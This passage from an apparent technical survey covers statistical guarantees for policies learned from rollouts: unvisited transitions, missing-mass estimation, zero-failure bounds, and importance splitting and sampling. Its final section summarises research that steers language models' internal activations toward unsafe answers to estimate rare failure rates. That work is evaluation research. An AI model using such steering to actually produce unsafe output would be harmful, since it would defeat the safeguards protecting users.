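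A four-state system shows the failure. The start state leads to a waiting state with probability 0.8 and to s₂ and s₃ with probability 0.1 each, and both of these lead back to the start. At each step in the waiting state, the system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving, and 99% of exits go to s₂. Every state eventually reaches every other, so the refined conditioning is perfect. A sample of a thousand short runs, each stopped at the first repeated state as in the paper, would normally satisfy the theorem's condition at ε = 0.1. More than 99% of such samples would contain no exits from the waiting state, so smoothing would give both exits the same probability. The learned chain would then reach s₂ before s₃ with probability of about 0.5, although the true value is 0.89.

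Returning to the original conditioning repairs this but requires more data. The robot's factor is 10 under either definition.

The last weak point is Chen's rule, which checks after every observation whether to stop. Budde and colleagues describe Chen's sequential methods as sound in experiments but not fully proven. There is no proof for probabilities near 1/2, and the proof for other probabilities covers errors in only one direction. For a single property, the assessor can avoid the issue by fixing the number of runs at 185. For all CTL properties, even a complete proof would not be enough, because the algorithm keeps sampling a state after that state's stopping condition is met, until every other state has enough visits. Confidence sequences would cover this case.

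### Experiments

Bazille and colleagues tested five small systems with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and counted the transitions they had to observe:

| System | States | One time-to-failure property | All CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-state chain | 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| another three-state chain | 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| uniform, all states connected | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| failure and repair of nine components | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
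| uniform, all states connected | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

For four of the systems, covering all CTL properties took about three to eight times as many transitions as covering one property. But these counts rely on the refined conditioning and the faulty row bound, so they are lower than the number of transitions a valid guarantee would need. The unrefined conditioning factor was above 20 on the systems tested, and the number of visits grows with the square of that factor.

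They also repeated the learning 1,000 times on each three-state chain and compared the learned time-to-failure probability with the true one. The error stayed within 0.1 in 999 runs on one chain and 995 on the other, well above the 950 implied by the guarantee. This is good evidence for the single-property guarantee on small systems. The experiment doesn't test whether one learned chain is accurate for all CTL properties, or what happens when states have many successors.

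For very large systems, the paper covers only one property at a time, since a guarantee for all of CTL would require repeated visits to every state. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it reports 506 runs for a protocol model with ten billion states, compared with 38,000 under Okamoto's bound. The size of the model doesn't matter because the method is again equivalent to counting runs. But Massart's inequality gives 506 when the assessor already knows the probability is 0 or 1. Chen's rule as stated in the paper would require 1,007 runs.

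The repair system needed about 1,350 times as many transitions for all CTL properties as for one, and the test was so slow that the researchers ran it only once. The system has nine components, three of each of three types, and the state in which all nine have failed is extremely rare. A CTL property can depend on what happens after that state, so the algorithm has to visit it many times, whereas the time-to-failure query depends only on how likely the system is to reach it. When no run fails, Chen's rule stops after 46 runs, which would fit the 1,386 transitions if each run had about 30. Seeing no failures in 46 runs only bounds the failure probability at roughly 0.1, which is little help for a failure this rare.

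A better estimator can't remove the need for more data when some states are rare. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) prove in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* that, for any method, the amount of data needed to learn a whole chain from one long recording depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and how quickly the influence of its past fades. Bazille and colleagues suggest restricting the guarantee to a subset of CTL that concerns only the important events, or using simulation methods that make rare states more frequent.

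## States and transitions never visited

The guarantee for all CTL properties requires the assessor to know which transitions are possible. Recorded runs show only some of them, and a chain learned from those runs treats any state or transition that does not appear in them as impossible.

### How a missing transition becomes a zero

Suppose the robot's room has an open stairwell, and on average the robot drives into it once in every 10,000 visits to "clear". The 1,000 recorded runs made 1,270 visits to "clear". The probability that none of them led to the stairwell is

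0.9999^1270 = 0.88.

The stairwell is absent from the data. Even if the assessor adds a "stairs" state by hand, the estimated probability of moving there is 0/1,270. The model therefore has no path to "stairs", so the model checker returns exactly 0 for `P=? [ F "stairs" ]`, whatever its precision setting.

The error here is small. A run visits "clear" 1.27 times on average, so the true probability of a fall is about 0.00013 per run. But a robot that patrolled the room and never finished would be certain to fall eventually, and a chain learned from 1,270 visits to "clear" would most likely still give a fall probability of 0.

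Counting failures in complete runs avoids this problem. If both falls and collisions count as failures, the upper limit of 0.0063 covers every route to failure, including routes that no run has taken. The problem does affect results that depend on the chain's structure, such as a monitor's estimates. It also affects the robot's interval chain, which allowed only two moves out of "clear" and so ruled out falling or colliding directly from that state.

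### Splitting off the unknown part

Every run either stays in the visited set or leaves it, so

P(fail) = P(fail and stay) + P(fail and leave) ≤ P(fail and stay) + P(leave).

The last term is the escape probability. The inequality covers the worst case, in which every run that leaves the set fails. If anything, a chain with the correct proportions among visited transitions overstates the first term, because it also gives those transitions the small share of probability that belongs to unseen ones.

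Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, use this split to analyse models too large to explore completely. In their example, cosmic radiation causes a dangerous bit flip in an aircraft's computer with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which triggers a recovery procedure with many states. Treating every flip as a crash changes the answer by at most 10⁻¹⁰, so the analysis can skip the recovery procedure.

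Křetínský and Meggendorfer call a set of states an ε-core if the probability of ever leaving it is below ε. Ignoring everything outside an ε-core changes the probability of reaching any target by less than ε. If a set is not an ε-core, ignoring everything outside it gives an error of at least ε in the probability of leaving the set. The same ε therefore bounds the error of every reachability query, including those the assessor thinks of later. But they calculate the probability of leaving the set from a known model, whereas an assessor with only recorded runs has to estimate it.

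### Checking with fresh runs

The runs that defined the visited set can't test it, because by construction none of them leaves it. The assessor should instead freeze the set, make new runs of the same policy and count how many go outside it. Each new run is an independent trial, so the exact binomial interval applies. If none of n runs leaves the set, the 95% upper limit on the escape probability is the solution of

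(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes the rule of three, which gives an escape probability of at most 0.003 with 95% confidence if there are no departures in 1,000 new runs. Adding this to the robot's best interval-chain limit of 0.0079 gives a total limit of 0.0109. The two error probabilities also add, so the confidence in the total is only 90%.

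If one of 1,000 runs left the set, the limit on the escape probability would rise to 0.0047. The assessor can then add the new state or transition to the set, and the limit still holds, because enlarging a set can't make runs more likely to leave it. But an assessor who repeats the check with new runs until a check succeeds must divide δ among the attempts.

If new runs are too expensive, the assessor can build the set from 500 of the original runs, chosen without looking at them, and test it on the other 500. If no test run leaves the set, the limit is 0.006, which also applies to the larger set visited by all 1,000 runs.

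The check can detect a departure only if the abstract states distinguish it from what was already observed. A robot at the top of the stairs with no obstacle nearby would still be in the "clear" state, so the assessor wouldn't count it as a departure. More detailed states let the check detect more unfamiliar situations, but they also make departures more frequent and increase the limit.

### A known smallest probability

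Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out missing transitions. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, assume a known lower limit p_min on every positive transition probability. If a state has an exit that the runs missed, every visit had a chance of at least p_min of taking it. The probability of missing it in k visits is therefore at most

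(1 − p_min)ᵏ.

They use this to decide when to stop a run that might otherwise continue forever. In their example, a run moves back and forth between two states, t and u. If either had a rare exit to the target, the probability of reaching the target would be 1 instead of 0.5. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state are enough, because the chance of missing an exit of probability 0.01 on all 500 visits is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. An earlier method that used p_min and the number of states needed exponentially more runs as the number of states grew. Since a run can appear to be stuck several times before it really is, the algorithm requires more visits each time it finds a new candidate set.

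Daca and colleagues describe 1 − (1 − p_min)ᵏ as the probability that no exit exists, but strictly it is a confidence level.

The required number of visits grows as p_min shrinks. With p_min = 0.001, the chance of missing a transition in the robot's 300 visits to "near" could be as high as 0.999^300, or 0.74. Reducing this chance to 5% would take about 3,000 visits, which would require about 10,000 runs. Even then, if the stairwell exists, the assumption that every transition has probability at least 0.001 would be false, because the stairwell transition has probability 0.0001.

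Daca and colleagues consider the assumption mild in many applications. Chemists typically know limits on reaction rates, for example, and a program can read the smallest probability from a model written in the PRISM language. The assumption is harder to justify for a trained policy. A policy that samples its actions may choose some of them once in a million times. Grouping concrete states can also produce tiny probabilities, because a transition possible from only a few rare states has a low average probability over the group.

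### Known transitions and unknown probabilities

An engineer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can use smoothing to avoid assigning zero probability to those never observed. Painsky traces the idea to Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every morning so far. Laplace added one to the count of each possible event, so with n observations and k possible events, an unseen event gets probability 1/(n + k).

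For the robot, suppose a direct move from "clear" to "collision" is possible. Adding one to each of the six allowed transitions gives

```
x(clear) = (301/1273) · x(near) + 1/1273
x(near)  = (271/303) · x(clear) + 3/303
```

and x(clear) = 0.0040, twice the original estimate. Half of the increase comes from allowing a transition that no run contained. Adding 0.1 instead of one gives 0.0022. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference reflects only the assessor's prior belief about rare transitions.

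Smoothing works worst when there are many possible transitions. If "clear" had 1,000 possible next states and the runs had reached only two of them, adding one to each count would assign 44% of the probability to transitions that never happened in 1,270 visits to "clear".

A confidence limit uses the same knowledge without a prior. With no direct collisions in 1,270 visits to "clear", the 95% upper limit on the probability of that transition is 0.0024. Since a run visits "clear" 1.27 times on average, a transition probability at that limit would add about 0.003 to the failure probability.

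If k transitions are possible, dividing δ among them gives a limit of ln(k/δ)/n that holds for all of them at once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn that dividing δ among only the transitions that the runs missed lowers the actual confidence level, because the choice of transitions then depends on the data.

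Painsky proves a limit that doesn't depend on k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unseen outcome has a probability below

[q^(r−1) · (1 − q)ⁿ / δ]^(1/r), where q = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n),

for the value of r that makes the limit smallest. The proof uses the fact that the largest unseen probability can't exceed the r-th root of the sum of all unseen probabilities raised to the power r. Painsky's example is a report on cancer among Māori women and girls under 30 in New Zealand. It listed 58 new cases in a year, covering 37 of the 75 types studied. For the other 38 types, the limit is 0.089 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.126 from dividing δ among all 75. For the robot's 1,270 visits to "clear", the limit is 0.0063, however many next states are possible.

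This works because the probabilities of leaving a state add up to 1, so only a few can be large. The probabilities that a run visits various states can add up to much more than 1, since one run can visit many states. Colombi and colleagues study this case. If there are M possible states, the limit ln(M/δ)/n is still valid, which for 100 states and 1,000 runs gives 0.0076. If the number of possible states is unknown, they prove that no useful limit fixed in advance can be valid. For instance, if a million different hazards each appeared in 1% of runs, about 43 of them would be missing from 1,000 runs. They therefore derive limits from the observed frequencies, assuming that each item appears independently of the others, which isn't true of states along the same route.

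### Estimating the unseen from what appeared once

Many transitions can each be negligible and still be common in total. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass. The standard estimate comes from Good and Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher. For n independent observations, it is

(number of different items seen exactly once) / n.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the Good–Turing estimator by leaving out one observation at a time. The omitted observation is new relative to the others only if its item appears once in the full sample. The fraction of such observations therefore estimates the probability that the next one will be new.

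The same idea works for rollouts if the assessor leaves out whole runs, since steps within a run aren't independent. The estimated escape probability is then the share of the n runs that contain a state or transition found in no other run. On average, this estimate equals the escape probability for a visited set built from n − 1 runs.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) analyses a related estimate for observations that can each have several features, as a run can visit several states. The estimated number of new features in the next observation is the number of features seen in only one observation so far, divided by the number of observations. This is never lower than the run-based estimate, because a run with three states seen in no other run counts three times. With 1,000 runs and an average of ten features per run, the paper's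 error bound limits the typical error to at most 0.14 new features per run.

For the robot, both estimates are 0, because each of the five transitions occurs in at least two runs. They would be 0 with or without the stairwell. If only one run had ended in a collision, both would be 0.001.

*STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of test inputs to find errors in software. If no input has yet caused an error, the paper uses the estimate as an upper bound on the risk that the next one will, because an input that caused an error would show behavior not seen before. But the estimate can be too low by chance, so a certificate must add a margin to it.

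Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, provide one for independent observations of single items. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass exceeds the estimate by at most

(1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, this is 0.16, more than fifty times the 0.003 obtained from fresh runs with no departures. Reducing it to 0.003 would take about 2.8 million observations. Good–Turing is therefore useful for deciding whether to sample more, but fresh runs are better for a certificate.

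The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass can fail badly on a single long recording. Pananjady and colleagues consider a "sticky" chain that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one. Suppose there are a million equally likely states and the chain jumps with probability 0.01 at each step. A recording of 10,000 steps would visit about 100 states, so the missing mass is about 0.9999. But nearly every visited state appears many times in a row and only about one appears exactly once, so the estimate is about 0.0001.

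The WingIt correction leaves out a window of steps around each observation when checking whether its state appears elsewhere. The window must be much longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the chain's starting state to stop affecting its distribution. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the mean squared error is then at most on the order of the mixing time divided by the number of steps, regardless of the number of states. No method can do substantially better. With a mixing time of 100 and a million steps, this suggests a typical error of around 0.01, still too large for failures as rare as the robot's.

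*Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the method to other processes whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough, including some whose observed states depend on a hidden chain. This is useful because abstract states may lack the Markov property. The paper also estimates the total probability of the states seen once, of those seen twice, and so on, using WingIt for rare states and plain frequencies for common ones. The guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/6), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 64 times as much data.

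Both papers estimate the share of long-run time spent in unseen states, which can be much smaller than the escape probability. If a system spends 0.1% of its time in unseen states, a run of 1,000 steps includes one such step on average. The methods also assume that the system keeps returning to all its states. They can't account for a trap that the system would never leave, because a recording that entered the trap would have ended there.

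### Small sets that a policy rarely leaves

The visited set grows with every unusual run, which makes it hard to inspect. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz call a set of states a SafeZone if a policy's run leaves it with probability at most ρ, and they look for the smallest such set. This problem is NP-hard even for two-step runs with known transition probabilities, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

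Choosing the most visited states works poorly, because the set may contain parts of many routes but no complete one. For example, a reduced version of an office program could include the most popular functions but leave out saving. Keeping every state from a sample of runs produces a set that few new runs leave, but it can be far larger than necessary.

The algorithm starts with only the initial state and repeatedly samples a run. If the run contains m new states, the algorithm adds them all with probability 1/m, so it favours runs that need few additions. After each addition, it estimates the escape probability from fresh runs, each time allowing a smaller probability of error. It stops when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is the margin of error. With high probability, the true escape probability is then at most 2ρ + 2ε. If the estimates are accurate, the final set of states is on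 average at most twice as large as the smallest possible one.

Cohen and colleagues tested a policy on a grid of 900 positions. The policy moves right and then up, but drifts downwards 10% of the time. More than 80% of 2,000 test runs stayed entirely within a set of 250 positions. When limited to 60 positions, a method that chose frequently visited ones produced a disconnected set that contained no complete run. Other policies on the same grid led to very different sets.

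An escape probability of nearly 20% would be far too high for a safety certificate. The name "SafeZone" is also misleading, because the method doesn't check whether the states in the set are safe. For the robot, the set containing only "clear" and "finished" has an estimated escape probability of 0.236, because that is how often a run starts by approaching an obstacle. Adding "near" to the set reduces the estimate to 0.002, and the remaining escapes are the collisions.

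A small set is still useful if engineers can examine its states individually. Cohen and colleagues suggest this for robotic arms on an assembly line, where the manufacturer could test the usual states thoroughly and alert an operator when the arm leaves them. If the operator can always stop the arm safely, leaving the set no longer has to count as a failure.

Their estimation routine uses Hoeffding's inequality, so a margin of 0.003 at 95% confidence would take about 205,000 fresh runs for a single check.

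### States the policy never enters

Fresh runs can bound the probability of states that the policy rarely reaches, but not the danger of states that it never reaches by itself. Suppose the room has a ramp leading down to a loading bay, and the robot always turns away from it. The escape probability into the ramp is 0, so a million on-policy runs would contain no visits to it, and the check would correctly find no departures. But those runs would contain no evidence about what the robot would do if a person or another vehicle moved it onto the ramp.

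A learned chain has no counts for estimating the transitions out of "ramp", so without outside knowledge, each transition's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A program might fill the gap by making all next states equally likely. That wouldn't affect any query from "clear", because the chain can't reach "ramp" from there, but a failure probability calculated from "ramp" would be meaningless.

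Křetínský and Meggendorfer's cores can cover states that the current policy never visits but another policy would, because they are defined over every possible choice of actions. If an available action leads onto the ramp with probability ε or more, every ε-core must include the ramp, even if the current policy never takes that action. Calculating a core requires a model of the environment's transitions, and the core covers pushes by people or vehicles only if that model includes them.

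To collect evidence about the ramp, the assessor has to start runs there and let the policy choose the actions. If none of 1,000 such runs failed, the failure probability from those starting positions would be at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. The assessor would still need another source, such as site records, to estimate how often something pushes the robot onto the ramp.

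## Failures too rare to observe

Suppose all 1,000 of the robot's runs had ended safely. The estimated failure probability would be 0, although the robot might still fail once in 10,000 runs or once in a million. The difference between these rates matters for systems that run millions of times or that can kill people when they fail.

### What clean runs can show

The rule of three, used earlier to limit the escape probability, also applies to failures. A system that fails with probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent runs without a failure, so n clean runs give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million clean runs at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. The system also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A system with half the target failure probability would complete three million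 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the usual requirement for civil airliners at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one.

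### Why no analysis of the same runs can do better

No analysis of the observed runs can overcome this limit without further assumptions. Suppose system A never fails, and system B fails at the start of a run with probability p but otherwise behaves exactly like A. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, n runs of B contain no failure, and their records are then indistinguishable from records of A.

Now take any method that calculates an upper limit from the records and is wrong with probability at most δ, whatever the system. Let a be the probability that it gives a limit below p for A. For B, it gives a limit below p with probability at least a · (1 − p)ⁿ, and every such limit is wrong. Therefore

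a · (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ.

If the method always gives a limit below p for A, then a = 1 and the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the zero-failure bound again. With 1,000 runs, p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, a is at most 0.05005. An assessor who ignored the records and reported a limit below one in a million at random 5% of the time would do almost as well.

The proof covers learned chains, interval chains and any other analysis of the runs. An assessor can do better only by ruling out systems like B on other grounds or by getting access to more than recorded runs.

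One such ground is independence between failures. Butler and Finelli describe a system that runs three separately written versions of a program and takes the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same execution. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the probability that the system fails on a given execution is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability of a failure within an hour could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.01.

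Testing whether two versions fail independently is hard for the same reason: their joint failures can be too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and both fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an assessor who then assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

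Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't solve the problem either. For one program, Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates recorded as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

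### Bringing in prior evidence

A Bayesian assessor can combine the runs with earlier evidence, such as proofs about parts of the design. Littlewood and Strigini show how much the assessor's confidence depends on that evidence. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, t hours without a failure give only a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A development method's track record helps little, since by similar reasoning ten successes in ten projects give only an 11 in 12 chance of success in the next.

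Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Other researchers have tried to make prior beliefs safer to use. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, gave an early version of what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

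Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε, an ambitious engineering goal, and wants to show that it is at most p, a looser limit. After n clean trials, the confidence in p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

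The least favourable prior puts the good systems at ε, where they barely meet the goal, and the bad ones just above p, where they are most likely to pass every trial. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

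If p = 10⁻⁶, ε = 10⁻⁸ and θ = 0.9 for the robot, a thousand clean runs would raise the confidence from 90% to 90.009%, and reaching 95% would take about 755,000. Nearly all the confidence after 1,000 runs comes from the prior, so the assessor has to justify that 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning. They also show that no amount of clean driving can support a limit below ε, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect a lower failure rate.

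Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the probability that future runs will be free of failures. In a special case they credit to Strigini and Povyakalo, the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. If that probability is 90%, 1,000 clean runs guarantee at least a 97.4% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. A uniform prior would give about 50%. But a single failure would show that the software has faults, and the guaranteed chance would drop to zero unless the assessor had also stated beliefs about faulty software.

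Even a familiar prior can be very optimistic. With a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free trials to support a 99% chance of completing the next 46 without failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and the requirement rose to 46,861 trials under the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities. They also warn that small departures from independence between trials can matter greatly, and that demonstrating ultra-high reliability often remains infeasible.

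*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses the same method inside a Markov chain to estimate the transitions to catastrophic failure, which never occur in the data. A developer can also use the method to limit exposure while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer expands deployment in stages and relies at each stage only on a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead.

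### Absolute and relative error

An upper limit on the failure probability may be enough for a certificate, but an engineer comparing two designs needs an estimate of the probability itself. An absolute error margin is little help when failures are rare. If the true probability is one in a million, a margin of 0.01 allows an estimate 1,000 times too high.

A relative margin is a fraction of the true value. The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p gives approximately 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, relative accuracy depends on how many failures the assessor sees. A margin of 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 of them, and therefore about 384/p runs:

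| Failure probability p | Clean runs for an upper limit of p | Runs to estimate p within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1,500 | 192,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.8 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 384 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 384 billion |

The robot's original two collisions in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval whose upper end is about thirty times its lower end. Budde and colleagues mention two methods, AdaSelect and EBStop, that use the data to decide when a relative margin has been reached. With these methods, the assessor doesn't have to guess p in advance, but still needs more runs when failures are rarer.

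### Importance splitting

An assessor with a suitable simulator can generate rare failures more often and adjust the estimated failure probability to compensate. Importance splitting does this by breaking one very rare event into several less rare steps. It needs an importance function, which gives each state a number that should be higher when failure is more likely from that state.

Suppose a simulated robot falls down a stairwell once in a million runs. It comes within two metres of the edge in 1% of runs. From there it comes within half a metre 1% of the time, and from there it falls 1% of the time. The assessor proceeds as follows:

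1. Start 10,000 runs normally and stop each one when it comes within two metres of the edge or finishes. Suppose 104 reach the two-metre mark. Save the complete state of the simulator each time.
2. Start 10,000 new runs, each from a randomly chosen saved state. Suppose 93 come within half a metre. Save those states too.
3. Start 10,000 runs from the new saved states. Suppose 101 end in a fall.
4. Multiply the three shares: 0.0104 × 0.0093 × 0.0101 = 9.8 × 10⁻⁷.

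The standard error is about 10% of the value for each share and about 17% for their product. Counting falls in complete runs would take about 33 million runs to reach the same precision, compared with 30,000 partial runs here.

This calculation assumes that all saved states at a level are about equally dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the robots at the two-metre mark are moving fast and always continue to the half-metre mark, while the others never do. The average chance of continuing is still 1%, but a set of 100 saved states has about a 37% chance of containing no fast robots, which would make the final estimate 0. The estimates are still right on average, but they can vary widely, so the assessor should repeat the whole procedure and check how much they do.

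The importance function can also miss a route to failure. If a steering fault sent the robot straight over the edge in five runs per million, the first 10,000 runs would include such a fall only about 5% of the time. The assessor would usually report one failure per million instead of six. System B in the proof fails in the same sudden way, and splitting has no advantage over counting there. Earlier algorithms were also ineffective when a failure depended on unlikely timing, so *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives an importance function that takes account of timers.

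### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common by changing the probabilities in the simulator. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) describes it as ordinary statistical model checking on a biased chain, with each run weighted to correct for the bias. For each step with true probability p and biased probability q, the assessor multiplies the run's weight by p/q. The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs.

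In the stairwell example, the assessor could raise each of the three 1% probabilities to 50%. One run in eight would then end in a fall, and each fall would have a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. The average over all runs would be 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability of a fall. About 230 runs would match the precision of the splitting example.

The best possible biased probabilities multiply each transition probability from s to s′ by x(s′)/x(s), where x is the failure probability from a state. Every run then fails and has the same weight. x is unknown when the method is needed, but a learned chain can supply a rough approximation, both for choosing biased probabilities and as an importance function for splitting. A poor approximation makes the estimated failure probability less precise but still correct on average, provided that the biased simulator can produce every kind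 of failing run. It can also make one route to failure so unlikely that it never appears in the runs.

Another way to choose the biased probabilities is to improve them in rounds, using the failing runs from each round to set the probabilities for the next. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) does this, but the first round must produce at least a few failures.

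For a trained policy, the assessor can change only the policy's choices. If π is the original policy and π′ the altered one, the environment's probabilities cancel and the weight of a run is the product of

π(a | s) / π′(a | s)

over its steps. The assessor then needs the policy's action probabilities but no model of the environment. This doesn't help with failures that come mainly from rare events in the environment.

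Splitting and importance sampling can't be done with recorded rollouts. Splitting continues a run in different ways from a chosen moment, which a recording doesn't allow. It needs a simulator that can save and restore complete states, including the policy's memory, and that behaves randomly enough for the copies to diverge. Importance sampling reweights runs, but if every recorded run ended safely, the estimate is still 0. It needs a system that can run with altered probabilities and report the original ones. In both cases, the result applies to the real system only as far as the simulator is accurate.

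### Very small numbers from a learned chain

A learned chain is a simulator that the assessor can restart and alter. This makes it easy to calculate a tiny failure probability to many decimal places, but that precision applies only to the model. When the model's probabilities are given, as in the specification of the 64-state repair system, a precise answer about the model may be all the assessor wants. When they are estimated from rollouts, the calculated failure probability can be far more precise than the data justify.

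Suppose the robot has three brakes and rotates which one it tries first. When one fails, it tries the next, and it crashes if all three fail. In 3,000 stops, each brake was tried first 1,000 times and failed on ten of them, and the next brake always worked. A chain that gives every brake a 1% failure probability, whether or not another brake has just failed, puts the probability of a crash at 0.01³, or one in a million per stop.

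The exact 95% interval for ten failures in 1,000 uses is 0.0048 to 0.0183. The crash probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ if all three failure probabilities are at the low end and 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ if all three are at the high end. Jegourel and colleagues have proposed importance sampling for interval chains, in which transition probabilities are given as intervals like this one. Their method samples from one biased chain and uses the same runs for every chain within the intervals, since only the weights change. With each failure probability raised to 50%, the weight of a crash would range from 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these weights by the crash rate of one in eight gives the same two limits. The assessor then adds the sampling error at each end.

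Even this range assumes that the brakes fail independently. A second brake had to take over in only 30 recorded cases. None of those failed, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of a second failure is 9.5%, and there are no data on a third. If wet floors affect all the brakes at once, the crash probability could be close to 0.01 × 0.095, or about one in a thousand. Counting crashes directly gives about the same limit, because 3,000 stops without a crash support a bound of 3/3,000. Littlewood and Strigini raise a similar objection to Markov models of software, which typically assume that control passes between modules as the designer planned and so omit some of the errors that matter.

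Monitors also need good estimates in situations that ordinary runs rarely reach. In the stairwell example, 10,000 complete runs would come within half a metre of the edge about once, whereas the last stage of splitting starts 10,000 runs there. The learning program by Skurka and colleagues can also restart the system in such states, but it isn't designed specifically for rare failures. They define their ideal monitor by mean squared error, which gives little weight to rare dangers. If the true risk is 1% in one situation out of 10,000 and zero elsewhere, a monitor that always reports zero has a mean squared error of only 10⁻⁸.

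### Rare failures of language models

Language models give an assessor more information than most systems do, because they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) they could produce. These probabilities make importance sampling practical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how Angell and colleagues steered a model towards unsafe answers by changing its internal activations, then corrected the estimated failure rate using weights based on the original model's probabilities. This method takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail.

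Parulekar and Liu study a simpler event, in which a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens for which this event has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They computed the reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, but even these values are noisy for the rarest tokens, for which the event would occur only about four times.

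Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the chosen token, so its estimate was 0. Parulekar and Liu instead used splitting on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their importance function scores activations by how far the chosen token is ahead of or behind the strongest other token. At each level, the program discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest and changes the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the level.

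The estimates were less biased than those of an earlier activation-based method, which tended to overestimate, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the program samples from a fitted distribution of activations that was inaccurate in the tails. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor worried about catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates.

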